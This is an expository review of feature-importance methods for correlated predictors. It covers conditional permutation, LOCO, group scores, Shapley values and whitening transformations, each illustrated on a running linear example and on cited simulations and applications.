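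Du and colleagues also describe a case where the redundancy runs in one direction. Let X2 be symmetric around zero with variance one, let X1 = X2², and let

Y = β1·X1 + β2·X2 + noise

Suppose the signal is β1X1 + β2X2, where X2 is standard Gaussian and X1 = X2². The two features are uncorrelated, but X2 determines X1, so X1 scores zero. Knowing X1 gives the size of X2 but not its sign, so the linear term β2X2 can still vary, and X2 scores β2². If β1 = 3 and β2 = 1, the signal has a variance of 19, but X1 scores 0 and X2 scores 1. If β2 is zero, both features score zero even though X1 produces the entire signal.

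Near-copies are common in sensor data. In *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) used 7,384 hourly records from a Turkish gas turbine to score nine sensor measurements as predictors of its nitrogen oxide emissions. The scores were low, which they attribute to the strong correlations between the measurements.

### Is the shrinkage a distortion?

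Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion". They regard β² as the feature's intrinsic importance and the factor 1 − ρ² as interference from the other features. They accept that a score of zero for an exact copy is technically correct, since removing the copy does not reduce accuracy. But they expect users to misread the zero as meaning that the prediction does not depend on the feature.

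*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats this underestimation as just as worrying as extrapolation. In the running example, it would rank X1, which has a coefficient of 5, below an independent feature with a coefficient of 1 once the correlation between X1 and X2 exceeded 0.98. The paper aims to explain how a given model turns inputs into predictions, and in this model a unit change in X1 moves the prediction by 5 whatever X2 is. This matters if someone later controls the two features separately, breaking the correlation.

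Hooker and Mentch call the same shrinkage a "compensation effect" and still recommend conditional replacement or refitting, because both avoid extrapolation. They tested four such methods on their ten-feature simulation, this time with 200 cases. Two of the four retrain the model after shuffling or resampling the feature, which makes the feature useless without changing the number of inputs. All four ranked the features in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear regression, apart from random variation, and all ranked X1 and X2 lower when they were correlated. This agreement supports the claim that the methods estimate the same quantity, but it doesn't show that the quantity is the one an analyst should want.

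In Hooker and Mentch's example with hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in an ordinary forest, but low when they retrained the forest after the shuffle. The data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains the drop. They warn that someone choosing features by the ordinary score might have kept temperature instead of year and ended up with a worse model.

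Both sides accept the mathematics but want the score for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for X1 when X2 is already on record needs the score of 9, because it measures the accuracy lost by dropping X1, while someone checking what a pricing formula responds to needs the score of 25. The critics also differ in their aims. Verdinelli and Wasserman would give X2 a score of zero because the true regression function does not use it, whereas Du and colleagues want a positive score because X2 carries part of the signal. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, includes a method closer to Du and colleagues' aim, called leave-one-covariate-in. It compares a model trained on one feature alone with a model that has no features, which gives 25 for X1 and 16 for X2.

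Even when choosing features, a zero means only that the analyst can remove this feature if the others stay. Discarding both the metres and the feet columns because each scores zero would raise the error by 9. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that no feature is a function of the others, which makes the smallest sufficient set of features unique. The analyst can avoid the mistake by removing one feature at a time, as with diluted scores, or by scoring the copies as a group.

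Some researchers propose Shapley values as a compromise. These average a feature's LOCO score over all subsets of the other features. In the running example, X1 adds 25 without X2 and 9 with it, so its Shapley value is 17. X2 adds 16 without X1 and nothing with it, so its value is 8, and the two values sum to 25. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that this solves the problem. With ten exact copies of an important feature, each copy gets a tenth of the signal, and with many more copies they would all look unimportant again. Computing Shapley values can also require refitting the model thousands of times.

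### Cheaper refitting

Scoring 100 features with LOCO means training 101 models. The shortcut that needs the least compute, called dropout in this literature, sets the feature to its mean in every case and runs the data through the original model. In the running example, this changes every prediction from 5·X1 to zero and raises the error by 25. Dropout reproduces the marginal score here because the model isn't retrained, so its weight can't shift to X2.

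Sun and Raskutti use dropout only as a starting point and then let the model adapt:

1. Train the full model on three quarters of the cases.
2. In those cases, replace the feature with its mean.
3. Continue training from the full model's parameters, with some of the cases set aside for validation.
4. Stop when the validation error has not improved for several rounds.
5. On the remaining quarter of the cases, subtract the full model's error from the new model's error.

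The "warm start" means starting from the full model, and "early stopping" is step 4. In the running example, training would gradually raise the weight on X2 from 0 towards 4. At a weight of k, the score is 9 + (4 − k)². It starts at the dropout value of 25, falls to 10 when k is 3, and settles at 9. Stopping too soon leaves the score too high, while training too long wastes time and can overfit. The method works for models that improve in small steps, such as neural networks and boosted trees (sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones).

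To test it on correlated features, Sun and Raskutti simulated 5,000 cases with six features and the outcome

Y = 1.5·X1 + 1.2·X2 + X3 + noise

The simulation was repeated ten times at each of several correlations between X1 and X2. The correct score of X1 is 2.25 · (1 − ρ²), which falls to 0.81 at a correlation of 0.8. Dropout overestimated the score by more as the correlation rose, as expected, because it never adjusts the model to rely on X2 in place of X1. The early-stopped scores stayed accurate for both neural networks and boosted trees.

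In a second simulation with 100 features, the method was faster than full retraining and approximated the results of retraining better than dropout. It also took much less time than LazyVI, a similarly precise method from *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022). LazyVI corrects the full model's parameters once instead of continuing training. It estimates the correction by regressing the errors of the dropout predictions on the network's gradients, which measure how each prediction responds to small changes in the parameters. Most of LazyVI's running time went to choosing the penalty for this regression by cross-validation.

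*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) extends LazyVI to yes-or-no outcomes and again finds scores close to those from retraining. The method uses a matrix with one row and one column per case, which would take up about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 cases.

Another approach, described in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), trains an ensemble of many small models, each on a random subset of cases and features. The analyst can then remove a feature without refitting by averaging only the models that never used it. To score a case, they average only the models that did not train on it, so they need no held-out data. However, the scores describe this ensemble, which may not be the model the analyst wants to explain.

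### Why confidence intervals fail near zero

Strong correlation pushes conditional scores towards zero, where the usual confidence intervals fail for the same reason as the uncorrected test for zero importance: the score is quadratic. In a linear model, it contains the square of a coefficient β. If the estimated coefficient is β + e, the error in its square is

(β + e)² − β² = 2·β·e + e²

With 2,000 training cases in the running example, e is typically about 0.04. For X1, the first term is about 0.4 and the second only 0.0016, so the error is nearly Gaussian and shrinks like 1/√n. A standard interval assumes this kind of error. For X2, β is zero, so the error is just e², which is never negative, has a skewed distribution and shrinks like 1/n.

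*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) states the general version in terms of the influence function, which approximates, to first order, how much each case shifts the estimate. When importance is zero, the influence function is zero for every case, so the usual standard error formula no longer describes the uncertainty. Sun and Raskutti observed the effect in 100 simulated data sets with 5,000 cases each. Their 95% intervals for neural networks contained the true score about 95% of the time at correlations up to 0.8, but far less often at a correlation of 1, where the true score is zero. For boosted trees, coverage was already poor at high correlations.

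The 2020 paper fixes this by estimating the errors of the full and reduced models on separate halves of the data. Each estimate has an ordinary Gaussian distribution, and the random parts no longer cancel when the analyst subtracts one from the other. This makes the interval valid but wide. With 2,000 test cases in the running example, the interval for X2 would extend about 0.12 on either side of zero. That is small compared with X1's score of 9, but a weak feature could go undetected. In the simulations of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, this version of LOCO had little power and needed large samples to control false positives.

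Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the interval at each end by the standard deviation of the outcome divided by √n, which is about 0.11 for 2,000 cases here. They call this method ad hoc, along with the sample split and a third method that adds random noise, because all three are designed to make the interval too wide when the score is zero. As far as they knew in 2023, nobody had found an interval that is valid everywhere and as narrow as possible near zero.

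Later work treats features whose importance is exactly zero separately. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), which scores features by how well they explain differences in a treatment's effect, first tests whether the importance is zero. If the test can't reject zero, the analyst adds the value zero to the ordinary confidence interval. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses randomisation tests when the importance is zero. Small positive scores remain difficult because, in a limited sample, their errors are a mixture of the kind that occurs at zero and the kind that occurs at larger scores.

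## Scoring correlated features as a group

A near-copy of another feature has a conditional score close to zero, and its marginal score depends on how the model divides weight between the two. Both problems come from scoring features one at a time. Group importance avoids them by giving a single score to a set of features, which the analyst permutes, removes or replaces together. But this score doesn't distinguish between the members of the set, and the analyst has to decide which features belong in it.

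### Shuffling several columns together

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*, extended Breiman's score to groups of features. The method is the same as for one feature, except that the analyst applies the same reordering to every column in the group. If a case receives its new X1 from another case, it also receives its new X2 from that case, so every pair of X1 and X2 values in the shuffled data comes from a real case. The shuffle breaks the group's links with the outcome and with features outside the group, but preserves the links between features within it.

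In the running example, the correct model is 5·X1. Shuffling X1 and X2 together changes its predictions exactly as much as shuffling X1 alone, so the pair's halved score is 25. The table shows what happens when a fitted model moves some of the weight from X1 to X2.

| Model | Halved score of X1 | Halved score of X2 | Sum | Halved score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5·X1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
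| 4·X1 + X2 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 24 |
| 2.5·X1 + 2.5·X2 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

The sum of the separate scores falls by half, but the pair's score falls by only a tenth, and that drop occurs because the last model predicts worse. If the two features are exact copies, the pair's score stays at 25 however the model divides the weight between them.

Gregorutti and colleagues prove a general formula for outcomes in which the group's effect simply adds to the effect of the other features. The unhalved score is then twice the variance of the group's contribution. For two features with variance one, coefficients a and b, and correlation ρ, this gives

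halved group score = a² + b² + 2·ρ·a·b

The first two terms are the separate scores, and the third is the part they leave out. The third term is zero if the features are uncorrelated, positive if they are positively correlated and have coefficients of the same sign, and negative if their effects partly cancel. The formula extends to any number of features. In the earlier example of dilution with 62 features, the separate halved scores add up to 0.03, while the group's score is 0.96, which is all the variance the features explain.

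### Permuting, refitting, or keeping only one group

If a group is independent of all the features outside it, its marginal and conditional scores agree. In the running example, permuting the pair, refitting without it, and replacing it conditionally on the other eight features all give 25. The methods give different scores when groups are correlated with each other. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) compares four scores. The table shows them for X1 and X2, with each treated as its own group.

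| Procedure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the group | 25 | 0 |
| Permute all other groups, and compare with permuting everything | 25 | 0 |
| Remove the group and refit | 9 | 0 |
| Refit with only this group, and compare with predicting the mean | 25 | 16 |

Permuting every group except one and refitting the model on that group alone are both meant to measure how well the group predicts by itself. They give different results for X2 because permutation keeps the original model, which assigns X2 no weight, whereas a refitted model can learn to use it.

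Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. Group A contains noisy versions of a hidden variable U, group B contains almost exact copies of the features in A, and group C contains noisy versions of a variable V that is independent of U. The outcome is 2·U + V plus a little noise, and the model is a support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships. The scores below are not halved.

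| Group | Permute the group | Permute all others | Refit without it | Refit with only it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| B | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Refitting without a group makes C look like the only group that matters, although U accounts for four times as much of the outcome's variance as V. Permuting groups instead can understate the importance of A and B. If the model gave A and B equal weight, permuting either one would raise the squared error by 2, the same as for C, but permuting both together would raise it by 8. Grouping removes the dilution within A and within B, but not between them.

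Au and colleagues recommend permutation when groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it is cheaper, and refitting when they are correlated. Refitting has the same trap here as with exact copies, because dropping both A and B would lose most of the signal. Their sequential procedure guards against this:

1. Split the data at random into training and test cases.
2. Train one model per group, and keep the group whose model improves most on predicting the mean.
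3. Add each remaining group in turn, refit, and keep the addition that lowers the error most.
4. Stop when the improvement falls below a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat with new random splits, and count how often each combination of groups occurs.

In 100 splits of the simulated data, the procedure chose A first 46 times and B first 54 times. It always added C next, which lowered the average squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. Whichever of A and B remained passed the very low threshold of 0.001 in only 15 splits. A and B were chosen first about equally often, and having both helped little, which shows that they are interchangeable. But because the search adds one group at a time, it can miss two groups that help only in combination.

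### Choosing the groups

Sometimes the subject matter suggests the groups, such as the columns that encode a single categorical feature or the readings of one sensor. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, sorted 3.65 million objects from sky surveys into galaxies, quasars and stars, and grouped the features by physical meaning. They measured importance as the drop in the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) averaged over the three classes. Three features that describe an object's apparent size, all functions of the same radius, scored 0.0021 when permuted together, while their separate scores added up to 0.0007.

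Redshift, which formed its own group, scored 0.53, far more than any other group. Yet training a new model without redshift lowered the average F1 score only from 0.983 to 0.954. For galaxies, several colours are strongly correlated with redshift, so the new model could use them as substitutes. It also relied much more on size, whose group score rose to 0.14. Sadeghi and Karami stress that this score measures the model's reliance on size, not the value of the extra size features they had constructed. When they added those features to the raw measurements, which already include the radius, performance fell slightly.

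Where no natural groups exist, an algorithm can form them from the correlations. The documented example in scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* uses breast cancer data, for which a random forest classifies about 97% of test cases correctly. Even so, shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy on the training cases by at most 0.012. The example deals with this as follows:

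1. Compute the rank correlation of every pair of features. This is the correlation between their ranks, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship.
2. Define the distance between two features as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.
3. Start with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters, recording the distance at each merge. The distance between larger clusters follows Ward's method, which favours compact ones.
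4. Inspect the resulting tree, choose a cutoff, and ignore all merges above it.
5. Keep one feature from each cluster and train a new forest on these.

The new forest is also about 97% accurate, so the discarded features were largely redundant. But the procedure selects features rather than scoring groups, and the result can depend on which feature represents the cluster. In the running example, keeping X1 gives a halved score of 25, while keeping X2 gives 16 and raises the model's error by 9. scikit-learn keeps whichever feature in each cluster comes first in the data.

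The cutoff matters even more. In the twelve-feature simulation from *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, X1 to X4 have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and the rest are independent. By the distance defined above, X1 to X4 are 0.11 apart and unrelated features are 1 apart. The table shows the halved group scores under the correct model for four cutoffs, using the exact correlations.

| Cutoff | Cluster containing X1 | Score | Cluster containing X5 | Score |
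|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | X1 | 25 | X5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | X1 to X4 | 135 | X5 | 25 |
| 1.1 | X1 to X4 | 135 | X5 to X12 | 54 |
| 2 | all twelve | 189 | all twelve | 189 |

The model and data are the same in every row, but X1's cluster ties with X5's in the first row and scores more than five times as high as X5's in the second. The scikit-learn example uses a cutoff of 1, chosen by looking at the tree. Two single features are never more than 1 apart, so at this cutoff at most one feature can remain alone, and features with almost no correlation may share a cluster. This does little harm if the analyst permutes the whole cluster, but keeping only X5 from the cluster X5 to X12 would discard X6 and X7, which carry 29 units of signal.

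Rank correlation also misses the dependence between a feature and its square when the feature is symmetric around zero, so the algorithm treats the two as unrelated.

### Replacing a group conditionally

Grouping does not remove correlation between groups, so a group that adds nothing can still get a positive permutation score because it is correlated with groups that do. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, address this with block-based conditional permutation, which applies residual permutation to whole groups. A random forest predicts all the features in the group from the features outside it, leaving each test case with one residual per feature in the group. The analyst then shuffles the residuals across cases, using the same reordering for the whole group. The rest of the procedure, including the test, is the same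 as for a single feature.

Each case receives a complete set of residuals from another case, which preserves the relationships among features in the group. The forest's predictions preserve the group's relationships with outside features. A second version draws the replacement values from the forest's leaves instead of shuffling residuals.

Chamma and colleagues prove that, for a group that adds nothing beyond the other features, the score approaches zero as the training and test data grow, and the ratio used in the test approaches a standard Gaussian distribution. The proof assumes, among other things, that the outcome model approaches the best possible one fast enough and that the replacement step amounts to sampling from the correct conditional distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to the single-feature test because the score and its variability approach zero together, and this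 objection also applies to the group version.

Chamma and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with ten groups of five features. Features within a group had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between groups varied from 0 to 0.8. One feature in each of five groups affected the outcome. With a neural network as the outcome model, both joint permutation and conditional replacement ranked the important groups well. But when the groups were strongly correlated with each other, joint permutation marked too many irrelevant groups as important, while conditional replacement kept false positives at or below the intended 5%.

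With a random forest as the outcome model, conditional replacement had fewer false positives than joint permutation had with the network, but still too many at the strongest correlations. The forest also explained only about 80% of the outcome's variance, compared with 95% for the network. Two of the scores defined by Au and colleagues assess a group on its own, one by permuting all other groups and the other by refitting the model with only that group. Both ranked the groups less accurately as the correlation between groups rose. This is expected, because an irrelevant group that is correlated with important ones predicts the outcome on its own.

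Large groups make the method slow because the forest has to predict many features at once. Chamma and colleagues add a layer to the neural network to compress each group into a few weighted sums, and then replace these sums instead of the original features. With 1,000 features in ten groups, this roughly halved the computing time, and the method identified the important groups about as well as it did without compression.

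They also used the method to predict age from the same UK Biobank data as before, now sorted into 16 groups of features. The largest group has 1,485 measures of connectivity between brain regions, and the smallest has a single demographic feature. Every group of brain features was significant at the 0.001 level except mean diffusivity, the average rate at which water diffuses through the tissue. Lifestyle and education were also among the top groups, so they seem to contain information about age that the brain scans don't. A model trained without the groups that weren't significant was about as accurate as the full one, with an average error of 2.9 years.

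That comparison supports dropping the groups that failed, but it doesn't show that all the others are needed. Mean diffusivity is defined as the average of the diffusion rates along three perpendicular directions, and each of those rates is also a group in the data. Any of the four groups can therefore be calculated from the other three, so exact conditioning should give all four a score of zero, as it does for copied features. The three directional groups passed anyway, probably because the forest only approximates this relationship and the weighted sums don't preserve it.

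### Groups in additive models

Additive models allow a group score without any shuffling. Such a model predicts with a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, centre each curve on zero and define a group's importance as

group importance = average over cases of | f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ) |

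where the sum runs over the features in the group. It is the average size of the group's combined push on the prediction, up or down. The outcome doesn't enter the formula, and neither does any artificial case, so extrapolation can't distort it.

In the running example, the model 5·X1 gives the pair an importance of 5 · 0.798 = 3.99, because the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is 0.798. With 4·X1 + X2, X1 scores 3.19, X2 scores 0.80 and the pair scores 3.86. Two exact copies with equal weights score 2.0 each and 3.99 together, whereas with squared errors their separate scores would add up to only half of the joint score. A group cannot score more than the sum of its members, but it can score less than any one of them. Copies with coefficients of 10 and −5 score 7.98 and 3.99 separately, and 3.99 together.

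Bosschieter and colleagues showed this cancellation with two features that had opposite effects. When the features were independent, the pair scored slightly higher than either one alone. As their correlation approached one, the joint score fell to zero because the two curves cancelled in almost every case.

Their main application predicts symptoms of depression from 154 features in nine groups, including sleep, personality, and life events and trauma. The data cover 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. Five of the groups scored higher than the most important single feature, emotional stability. Life events and trauma ranked first, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many features in this group are strongly correlated, so the model had spread the signal thinly over them.

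Grouped permutation produced a similar ranking, but it reversed the top two groups and placed neuropsychological tests fifth instead of third. Bosschieter and colleagues consider their own ranking more in line with research on depression, but agreement with that research is a loose standard for choosing between third and fifth place. A model trained on only their top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had sizeable scores. A group can score well and still be nearly redundant, as with A and B in the simulation by Au and colleagues.

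In a second application, with 105,336 hip replacement patients, a group of features describing the patient's community, such as local income, internet access and walkability, had about eight times the importance of race for predicting death within 90 days. It also scored higher than age and sex combined. The group contains more features than either comparison, so part of the difference may come from the number of features. For example, four independent features with equal coefficients score twice as much together as each does alone. Bosschieter and colleagues argue that size does not artificially inflate their score, and features without any effect do add nothing.

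The method is fast because it only adds up curves that the model already contains. On six of seven public data sets it ran about ten times faster than grouped permutation, and on the seventh it was only slightly faster. It works only for additive models.

### Removing related features before scoring one

Groups can also help to score a single feature. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* uses them to find the features that could mask the one of interest, so that the analyst can remove these before scoring it. The paper offers two procedures. One makes a separate list of related features for every feature:

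1. List the features that are correlated with feature j among cases with the same outcome.
2. Train one forest without the listed features, and another without the listed features and feature j.
3. Report the difference in accuracy as the importance of feature j.

The other procedure divides all the features into clusters and, in step 2, removes the rest of feature j's cluster. It uses spectral clustering, which treats the correlations as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak.

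In the running example, removing X2 first gives X1 a score of 25, and removing X1 first gives X2 a score of 16. The sum of 41 exceeds the total signal of 25 because both scores include the shared part. According to the paper, its scores are somewhat too high for this reason, but the excess should be negligible if the remaining features still predict well.

Step 1 could miss correlated features because it measures correlation among cases with the same Y. The correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.8 overall but only 0.25 among those cases, because Y nearly determines X1, so X1 varies little when Y is fixed. If the threshold for "related" were 0.3, the procedure would remove nothing, and the scores would be 9 and 0, as in ordinary LOCO.

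Another weakness of clusters is that each feature can belong to only one. In data on 210 wheat kernels, the length of a kernel's groove is correlated with the kernel's length, area and perimeter. Spectral clustering grouped groove length with kernel length and put area and perimeter in another cluster. Area and perimeter therefore stayed in the model and continued to mask groove length, and its score did not change. With the separate lists, which included all three related features, the score rose considerably.

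The same thing happened in three medical data sets. In the liver data, clustering missed the link between the enzyme alkaline phosphatase and direct bilirubin, so the enzyme's score stayed near zero. Clustering also separated resting blood pressure from age in the heart data and family history from weight in the obesity data. The separate lists included all of these links and raised the scores.

The paper checks the corrected scores against medical knowledge, such as the fact that age matters in heart disease. This is weak evidence that the corrections are the right size, because removing a feature's substitutes usually raises its score, whether or not the new score is right. The experiments give a good reason to remove related features before training instead of permuting them. Permuting several columns leaves some splits in the forest with only noise columns as candidates. Permuting one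 column had almost the same effect on accuracy as removing it, but permuting three or more lowered accuracy noticeably more than removing them.

### Group size and differences inside a group

Larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more features that can matter. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore divide a group's score by its number of features. Au and colleagues show how this can mislead. They simulated a group of six features, two of which affect the outcome, and a group of two features, one of which does. All three relevant features have the same coefficient. The larger group scores twice as much, but dividing each score by the group's size puts the smaller group ahead. An analyst who can use only one group would still want the larger one, while someone paying for each feature might prefer the smaller.

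Correlation within a group also affects its score. Au and colleagues built three mutually independent groups of features with identical coefficients but different strengths of correlation within each group. In a random forest, the group with the weakest correlations had less than half the permutation score of the group with the strongest. The trees often made their first split on a feature from the strongly correlated group, even one with no effect of its own. Au and colleagues regard the unequal scores as a failure to recover the groups' equal importance. However, some of the gap may reflect a real difference in importance, because the variance of a group's contribution depends on its correlations as well as its coefficients.

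The most basic limitation of a group score is that it doesn't rank the features inside the group. A score of 25 for X1 and X2 together doesn't show whether one or both of them affect the outcome. Au and colleagues suggest splitting the score with Shapley values. If the analyst refits the model for each subset of features, X1 gets 17 and X2 gets 8, as calculated earlier. If the analyst instead permutes the missing features, as Au and colleagues do in their experiments, X1 and X2 get 25 and 0 with the correct model, and 20 and 4 with the model 4·X1 + X2. Each split adds up to the pair's score, but the analyst again has to choose between measuring the information in a feature and measuring the model's use of it.

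Shapley values take much less computation for groups than for single features. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, whereas three groups of ten have only eight. A group's Shapley value equals the sum of its features' Shapley values unless the model contains interactions among three or more features that cross the group's boundary, so a difference between the two indicates such interactions. But Shapley values don't remove the effect of correlation between groups. When Chamma and colleagues tested a grouped version, its accuracy fell from about 0.95 to about 0.76 as the groups became more strongly correlated, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

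When the aim is to select groups, removing one group at a time and recalculating the scores works better than scoring the groups only once. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated 30 curves recorded over time and treated the numbers describing each curve as a group. Four curves determined the outcome, and the two most influential each had ten near-copies among the other curves. At first, these two curves and their copies scored much lower than the two weaker curves, which had no copies. Discarding curves in the order of these first scores left about twelve curves at the lowest prediction error, while recalculating the scores after every removal reduced this to five.

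## Training on uncorrelated components

Conditional and group scores work around the correlation between features, but an analyst can also remove it before training. The analyst replaces the features with uncorrelated variables, called components, trains a model on them, and scores them by ordinary permutation. However, there are infinitely many ways to make features uncorrelated, and the scores depend on which one the analyst picks.

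### The procedure

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the features from the training cases. This is a table with the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.
2. From this matrix, calculate weights that turn the features into uncorrelated components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features.
3. Apply the same weights to the training cases and the held-out cases.
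4. Train the model on the components.
5. Shuffle one component at a time in the held-out cases, and record the rise in error.

The weights usually also give every component a variance of one, in which case the transformation is called whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write the weights as a matrix W and the covariance matrix as Σ. W whitens the features exactly when

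WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

If one W satisfies this equation, so does every rotation of it, which is why there are infinitely many solutions.

Uncorrelated components of Gaussian features are also independent, so shuffling one can't create an implausible case. Marginal permutation, conditional permutation and LOCO therefore all give a component the same halved score. In a linear model that score is the component's squared coefficient, and the scores add up to the variance of the signal. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions for Functional Data Using Principal Component Analysis* (2020) applies the procedure to features that are whole curves. It reduces the curves to a few uncorrelated numbers, trains a neural network on those numbers, and permutes them.

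### Five transformations and their scores

Take X1 and X2 from the running example, with a correlation of 0.8 and the correct model 5·X1.

**Principal components** follow the directions in which the features vary most. The first component has the largest variance that any direction can have, the next has the largest variance among directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For two features with equal variances and a positive correlation, these are the sum and the difference. Scaled to variance one, they are

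P1 = (X1 + X2)/√3.6 and P2 = (X1 − X2)/√0.4

Since X1 is half the sum plus half the difference, 5·X1 equals 4.74·P1 + 1.58·P2. Squaring the coefficients gives scores of 22.5 and 2.5.

**Symmetric whitening**, also called sphering or ZCA, rotates the features to their principal components, scales these to variance one, and rotates them back. Each component then corresponds to one original feature:

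Z1 = 1.49·X1 − 0.75·X2 and Z2 = 1.49·X2 − 0.75·X1

In these terms 5·X1 is 4.47·Z1 + 2.24·Z2, so the scores are 20 and 5.

The **correlation-based form** of symmetric whitening first scales every feature to variance one, so the result does not depend on the choice of units. The scaling changes nothing here because X1 and X2 already have variance one. If X1 were recorded in units that made its values ten times larger, plain symmetric whitening would give 24.9 and 0.1 instead of 20 and 5. If the values were ten times smaller, it would give 10.8 and 14.2, and the component for X2 would rank first. The correlation-based form gives 20 and 5 in all three cases.

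**Cholesky whitening** depends on the order of the features. It keeps the first feature and replaces each later one with the part that the features before it can't predict. (Kessy and colleagues use a version that starts from the last feature.) With X1 first, X1 scores 25 and what is left of X2 scores 0. With X2 first, the model becomes 4·X2 plus three times the rescaled residual of X1, so X2 scores 16, which is what it explains alone, and the residual scores 9, which is the conditional score of X1.

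**Partial regression** replaces each feature with its residual after a regression on all the others. It treats all features the same way, but the residuals are usually still correlated, so it isn't a true whitening. With two features, it reverses the sign of the correlation, here from 0.8 to −0.8. A linear model trained on the two residuals has large coefficients that partly cancel, and the scores are 69.4 and 44.4.

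| Transformation | Component | Score | Component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | sum | 22.5 | difference | 2.5 |
| Symmetric whitening (both forms) | adjusted X1 | 20 | adjusted X2 | 5 |
| Cholesky, X1 first | X1 | 25 | residual of X2 | 0 |
| Cholesky, X2 first | X2 | 16 | residual of X1 | 9 |
| Partial regression | residual of X1 | 69.4 | residual of X2 | 44.4 |

Every row describes the same data and the same predictions. The scores in each whitened pair sum to 25, which is also the group score of X1 and X2, but a suitable rotation can split the 25 in any proportion. The analyst can't tell from the data which split is right, and so needs some other reason to choose one transformation.

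### Staying close to the original features

Kessy and colleagues compare whitening methods by how closely the components resemble the features. They prove that symmetric whitening minimises the total squared distance between features and components, and that its correlation-based form maximises the average correlation between each feature and its own component. Principal components instead capture as much of the variation in all the features as possible in the first few components. The table shows the correlation between each feature and its matching component for four measurements of 150 iris flowers.

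| Measurement | Symmetric | Correlation-based | Principal components | Cholesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Sepal width | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Petal length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Petal width | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The third principal component is barely related to petal length, so its score can't be used as petal length's score. Cholesky whitening keeps petal width intact, but the components for petal length and sepal length are only weakly related to the measurements they replace. For variable selection, where people want to understand the selected features, Kessy and colleagues recommend the correlation-based form.

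Zuber and Strimmer (2010), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, had already based an importance measure on it. A feature's CAR score is the correlation between the outcome and the feature's component, and the squared scores add up to the share of the outcome's variance that the best linear model explains. In the running example, the squared scores are 20/26 = 0.77 and 5/26 = 0.19. They equal the halved permutation scores from the table divided by the variance of Y, and can be computed without shuffling. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, note that R. M. Johnson proposed the same measure in 1966.

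X2 gets a positive CAR score although its coefficient is zero. Zuber and Strimmer defend this on the grounds that X2 is informative about Y, which puts them on the same side as Du and colleagues. How much credit it gets depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Score, component of X1 | Score, component of X2 | Correlation of each component with its feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
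| 0.5 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 0.76 |

Nearly identical features get nearly equal CAR scores, whatever their coefficients. Zuber and Strimmer consider this an advantage for selection, because correlated features then enter or leave the model together. In one of their simulations, with 50 cases and 40 features, the ten relevant features were all strongly correlated. Selection by CAR scores found 8.5 of them on average, with 0.6 false positives, while the lasso (a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) found 3.3, with 3.3 false positives. This design favors methods that keep correlated features together, because every feature in the correlated group was relevant.

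The last column of the table shows the drawback. Chang and Chen warn that the components resemble the features less as the correlation rises, so a component's importance may no longer represent its feature. When two features are nearly identical, each component reflects the difference between them as much as it reflects either feature.

### Choosing an order

Cholesky whitening instead assigns all the signal that correlated features share to whichever feature comes first. In the twelve-feature simulation from *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, X1 and X2 have the same coefficient and the same correlations with the other features. With the features in numerical order, X1 would score 127.7 and the residual of X2 only 6.7. Swapping the two columns would swap the scores.

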